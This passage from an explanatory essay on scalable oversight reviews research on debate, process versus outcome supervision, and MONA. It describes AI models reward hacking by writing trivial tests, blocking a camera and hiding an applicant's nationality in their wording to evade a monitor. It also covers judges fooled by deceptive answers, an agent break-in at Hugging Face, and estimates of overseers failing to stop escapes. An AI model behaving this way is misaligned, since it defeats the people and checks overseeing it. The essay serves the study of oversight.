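so a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. They then worked out how much skill in each game a model gains as its general ability rises, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when the deceiver's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's, the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time as the judge of a debate, 13.5% at Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% at spotting sabotage in a program, and 9.4% at stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated story. Oversight got worse as the gap widened. Even the debate result is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

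Such a judge would also make training very expensive. If its mistakes were random, a developer would need a few hundred times as many verdicts from it as from a judge who is right 75% of the time to be equally confident about which answers are good. If the mistakes weren't random, the model could learn to exploit them, and more verdicts wouldn't help.

These estimates already assume the best possible use of intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Iterated amplification rests on the same hope. Suppose the overseer has an 800-point advantage over a deceiver of equal general ability, and each side's skill at the game rises point for point with its general ability. Against a deceiver 800 points more capable, the overseer wins half the time. Adding one intermediate model splits the gap into two 400-point steps. Each step succeeds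 ten times in eleven, and both succeed 83% of the time. But if the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, extra steps lower its chance of success. With a 400-point gap, it succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two.

The games are simplified, and Engels and colleagues instructed models to deceive but didn't train them to. The estimates also measure how often an overseer wins, not how much performance a model loses. They are still a reason to keep the gap between the judge and the model small, for example by using the newest trusted model as the judge.

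### Why the conclusions differ

The studies measure different things, so a low rate of correct verdicts in one doesn't contradict a good training result in another. Engels and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues asked whether the overseer reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues mainly asked whether the trained model gives better answers. Wells and colleagues found that answers can improve while verdicts get worse.

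The two experiments also gave the models different amounts of room to improve. Kenton and colleagues argue that the problems in the Wells experiment were too easy, since its model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how long their model could reason. In the Kenton experiment, neither solving nor criticising was easy at the start. Kenton and colleagues also used a stronger judge and limited the critic's words, which probably explains much of why their judge stayed more reliable. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

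Older studies often hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. A critic could then help just by revealing a passage, which is easier than exposing a flaw in an argument the judge can already read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a reading task of this kind and reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after earlier attempts had failed. In the newer studies, the judge sees everything the critic sees, so gains are harder to get but more relevant to oversight.

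Studies do disagree about whether the critic must learn alongside the solver. Kenton and colleagues concluded that it must. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that adding a critic stopped the solver from overfitting to the judge, but that improving the critic brought no significant further gain. Instead of training the models, they imitated training by generating up to 20 attempts and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. They used only ten programming problems, which is too few to settle the question, but if an ordinary critic is enough, developers could avoid much of the instability and cost of training the solver and critic together.

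### Tasks with no known answer

All these measurements come from tasks with known answers, which developers could have used for training instead. On work such as open-ended research, the unaligned rival has no known answers either. If it trains on a judge alone, the mathematics results suggest that its model will learn to fool the judge and get worse. Scoring 2.6 points below training on known answers would then matter less than scoring 2.1 points above training on a judge alone and avoiding the later decline.

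That hopeful reading assumes that critics help as much on such work as they do in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. A step in a calculation is either right or wrong, and a judge can often check which. When the dispute is about whether an experiment is worth running, a judge may find it much harder to tell a confident, flattering argument from a sound one.

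There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution can contain an error and still end with the right number. So even when the critic found a real flaw, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. If the judge only had to decide whether an argument was sound, it would be enough for the critic to find a real flaw, such as a drug trial having no control group.

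Without known answers, it's also hard to tell which expectation is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training a smaller model with a smaller judge, then using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how this could go wrong. In that study, models trained by judges that reason before deciding learned to write deceptive answers that scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge. These answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark where a strong model does the scoring. The more powerful judge had the same weaknesses as the judges used in training, so its high scores were poor evidence that the answers were good.

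People can audit a sample instead, but they need a large one to detect a small loss. Suppose experts compare a model's answers at two stages of training, and the share of good answers has fallen from 75% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual level of statistical significance, they need to assess about 330 answers from each stage. To detect a fall of two percentage points, the size of the advantage debate had over the judge alone, they need about 7,600 from each. If each answer took a working day to assess, the smaller audit would occupy three people for most of a year, and the larger one would occupy about 60 people for the same time.

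## Whether rewarding approved steps costs performance compared with rewarding results

In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they reject it, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

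Developers can reward a model for results, but it may then learn to produce work that nobody understands. If they instead reward only steps that an overseer approves of, the model has little incentive to learn methods the overseer can't follow, even ones that would have worked.

### Marking the answer or the steps

Outcome supervision rewards the result, and process supervision rewards the steps that led to it. An algebra problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator, $x$. What is the numerator? Here are three invented solutions:

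| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the denominator | $3x - 7$ | $3x - 7$ | $3x - 7$ |
| 2. Set up the equation | $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ | $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ | $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ |
| 3. Cross-multiply | $5x = 2(3x-7)$ | $5x = 2(3x-7)$ | $5x = 2(3x-7)$ |
| 4. Expand | $5x = 6x - 14$ | $5x = 6x + 14$ | $5x = 6x - 7$ |
| 5. Solve | $x = 14$ | $x = 14$ | $x = 7$ |
| Reward for the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
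| Share of steps before the first mistake | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Solution B has sign errors in steps 4 and 5 that cancel out, so a program that checks only the answer gives it the same reward as A. Someone who marks the steps gives B and C the same score and shows where each went wrong. Marking the steps helps more when solutions are long, because a reward of 0 for a 100-step solution doesn't show which step to change. But it takes someone who can do algebra, while a computer can check whether an answer is 14.

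### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They counted wrong answers and had people check the reasoning behind right answers for mistakes. In each case below, the system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose one with the help of a reward model.

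| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from its own solutions that reached the right answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating solutions written by people | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating people, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
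| Imitating people, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising the steps made little difference to the number of wrong answers but greatly reduced flawed reasoning. The figures for reasoning are rough. The 12.4% figure, for example, would be 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake and 22.8% if only one did.

A reward model trained only on answers also reduced flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues were surprised that its scores agreed more closely with people's marks for the steps than with the answers it had learned from. This is probably because a mistake in the working usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict wrong answers also learns to spot mistakes. The researchers warned that the effect might be specific to these problems.

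Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder problems and much more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the labels. To test this reward model, they had another model write many solutions to each problem and checked whether the solution the reward model scored highest had the right answer. It did for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the reward model trained on steps picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

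The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. They trained every small model on the same solutions, labelled by the large reward model instead of by people. The models trained on steps still did better than those trained on results. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance rather than reducing it, as others had claimed for human feedback in general. They said nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

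The experiment left out the part of training where it would be hardest to get better performance by rewarding approved steps than by rewarding results. The model that wrote the solutions never learned from the reward model, so it couldn't learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The comparison was also more relevant to deployed systems than to systems in training. A deployed system needs a reward model to choose between solutions to new problems, because nobody knows the answers yet, and labels for steps produced a better reward model. But a developer who trains on problems with known answers can reward correct answers directly, without a reward model.

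### Why DeepSeek rewarded only results

The Chinese company DeepSeek did this on a large scale with R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without any worked examples from people (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek trained it by RLVR, mainly on mathematics and programming, and otherwise rewarded it only for putting its working and its answer in the right format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches without being rewarded for those habits. The researchers had left its reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover.

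The researchers had also tried rewarding steps, and they list this among their unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define. In algebra each line is a step, but it's much harder to identify the steps in a paragraph that compares two approaches and abandons one. It was also hard to tell whether a step was right, since labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Finally, the researchers wrote that using a model trained to score steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining this model takes more computation. They still found such a model useful for ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested.

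Labels were a problem because of the scale of the training. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million solutions (10,400 training steps with 512 solutions each). OpenAI's labellers had marked 75,000, about 1.4% as many. They labelled an average of 11 steps in each, whereas a single R1-Zero solution could run to tens of thousands of words.

*DeepSeek-R1* is strong evidence that a developer can train a model to excel at mathematics and programming without anyone approving its reasoning, but much weaker evidence that rewarding steps has to fail. Its account of a failed attempt to reward steps is one paragraph with no scores, and the researchers say the failure doesn't mean the approach can't produce good reasoning models. They also say that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on a reliable way to check answers. For tasks that lack one, such as writing, they trained the final model, R1, with learned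 reward models. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Step rewards after DeepSeek-R1

Researchers have since found cheaper ways to score steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method, in which a model finishes a solution several times from a given step. The step's score is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six out of eight reach it, the step scores 0.75. This method needs no human labels, but it can reward mistakes. In solution B, the wrong fourth line would score well if the model finishing the solution also tended to drop minus signs.

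*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different method, closer to what Uesato's team had found by accident. A judge reads a solution, marks each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Only the prediction about the final answer earns a reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, a judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning. It beat every other trained judge in the comparison but not o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. This result largely addresses DeepSeek's complaint about the cost of labels, but not its complaint about reward hacking, because a judge can do well on a fixed test and still be easy to fool when a model trains against it.

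To limit reward hacking, some developers reward steps only when the result is also right. Posterior GRPO gives a programming model extra reward for good reasoning, but only if the program works. *VeriGate* (2026) also tries to add step rewards while keeping the reliability of a checked answer. Results can also improve the judge that scores the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept the step labels fixed and added more examples labelled only by their results. As these increased from the same number as the step-labelled examples to nine times as many, the accuracy of models trained with the judge rose from about 63.2% to 65.8%.

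In some reinforcement learning, rewarding steps has worked better than rewarding results alone. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) compared the two on agents that analyse data. The model trained with step rewards scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, higher on both than the model trained only on results. The results-only model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, when its attempts had become too similar for it to discover much. With step rewards, the attempts stayed more varied and the model kept improving.

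DeepSeek also moved beyond rewarding final answers. A written proof has no final number to check, so for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) the company trained a model to find flaws in whole proofs and added a check to confirm that the flaws were real. The model that wrote the proofs then learned to find and fix problems in its own work before finishing.

These results weaken the argument that step rewards are impractical, but most of them don't apply to the particle accelerator. When step scores come from known answers, a baffling step that leads to the right answer still gets a high score, so this is direct training with more detailed feedback. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a judge that scores steps by how reasonable they look may teach a model to sound right while becoming less reliable.

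### Optimising one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a stricter rule, under which an agent learns long plans only if an overseer can see the point of each step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action at step $t$ that leads to the highest total reward from then on:

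$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Under MONA, training credits the action only with

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

where $r_t^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^{A}$ is the overseer's approval. She gives her approval according to how useful she expects the action to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The optimisation is short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from her.

This matters for reward hacks that take two or more steps, where an early action makes it easier for a later one to earn reward. In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those ten tests it passed.

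As an invented example, suppose that thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and that the program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. The totals are 1.5 and 1.9, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the choice of tests earns 0.9 either way, so training doesn't favor the trivial ones, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they inflate the program's score.

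The model trained with MONA earned less reward than the one trained in the ordinary way, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests, even though both models received the same feedback. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

In the second test, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, which the monitor didn't detect. It described a Welsh applicant, whom it should have accepted,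 as having a very low ratio of debt to income, and an English applicant with the same income and expenses as having very little money to spare. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

MONA lowered the score in this test, but the lost part of the score came from discrimination that the developer had tried to prevent. A lender that cared only about repayments might still prefer the model trained without MONA.

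The third test was a small simulated world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and was rewarded for both, while with MONA it pushed in a single box. Farquhar and colleagues also tried settings in between, where the agent optimised over several steps. Optimising over more steps generally helped the agent finish the task but made it more likely to block the camera. Even when they added a lot of random error to the overseer's approval, they could find a setting where the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

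### What the overseer's foresight leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it was brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

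How much performance an agent loses depends on what the overseer requires before she approves a step. The agent can get far beyond her if she only has to see why a step is useful, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one, but not if she approves only steps that she could follow up herself. She could also rely on better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market. But in the loan test, a trader in that market might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score without mentioning the trick, and the overseer would then reward it.

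In another version of the loan test, a trial replaced the overseer's forecast. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. So MONA has to avoid step scores that come from finishing a solution and checking the answer, even though they are easy to produce.

Approval is therefore likely to take a lot of work. A language model supplied it in the programming test, but on harder tasks each step might need approval from a person, or from a person with many assistants. Doing a research project to judge each step would not be feasible over millions of attempts, and the experiments don't show how much more work approval takes as tasks get longer.

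MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming test, the model could still write a program that just printed the expected outputs. The remedy is to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately, but this gives the overseer more steps to judge.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought better monitoring was enough for most purposes, since developers could probably notice and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. A year and a half later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the break-in, or measured how much it would reduce such an agent's performance.

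### Keeping the reasoning readable

Models trained only on results sometimes write steps that an overseer can't read and therefore can't approve. R1-Zero, for example, sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward that rose with the share of words in the right language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly reduced performance, but that the company kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

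R1 also began its training with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. It scored higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench (65.9% against 50.0%) and AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%), but lower on GPQA (71.5% against 75.8%) and a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). DeepSeek changed several things between the two models, so the differences can't be attributed to readability alone, but they don't suggest a large general loss of performance.

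Readable reasoning can still be untrustworthy, as the loan summaries were readable but carried a hidden message. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers not to combine a reward from a monitor with ordinary reinforcement learning over many steps unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. In their own test, though, the penalty for mentioning nationality may not have caused the hiding. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

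DeepSeek scored only R1's final summary when rewarding it for being helpful, to avoid interfering with how the model reasoned. It scored the reasoning as well when rewarding R1 for being harmless.

### When the restriction costs performance

A plan that scores well for reasons nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the score. Which is more likely depends on how good the score is and how extensively training searches. Suppose that one plan in 100 is excellent but incomprehensible, and one in 10,000 scores even higher by exploiting an error. A search through 100 plans has a 63% chance of including an excellent one and only a 1% chance of including an exploit. In that case, a developer who rejects every plan she can't understand mostly loses good ones. A search through 100,000 plans is almost certain to include an exploit, which will get the highest score, so rejecting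 it loses nothing of value.

If the score is exact, there are no exploits to find, and searching harder only increases the performance lost by restricting the AI to approved steps. This is true of Go and nearly true of mathematics with known answers. A developer who insists on approving each step in these domains will lose performance unless the extra detail in her feedback makes up for the ideas she rules out. The loss is smaller where she would recognise the best methods when she saw them, even if she couldn't have found them herself. It is also smaller where customers need reasons as well as answers, as in the case of a student who gets the right answer by copying solution B but learns to make two mistakes.

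In the loan and camera tests, agents trained the ordinary way earned their extra reward by breaking the rules, and MONA removed only that extra reward. Real tasks will often have both useful and harmful plans that the overseer can't understand. An agent rewarded for profit might find a better way to run a warehouse and a way to deceive suppliers, and an overseer who understands neither plan will approve neither. Debate or amplification would reduce this loss in performance if it helped her understand the warehouse plan.

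A finished particle accelerator is easy to judge by its results, because it either reaches its design energy or doesn't. But, as with cities, nobody can build thousands of accelerators to train a model. The developer would have to reward designs for how well they perform in a simulation, and a strong search would find designs that score well because of the simulation's errors. Refusing to build designs that nobody understands would then rule out some that work only in the simulation, along with any that would have worked if built.
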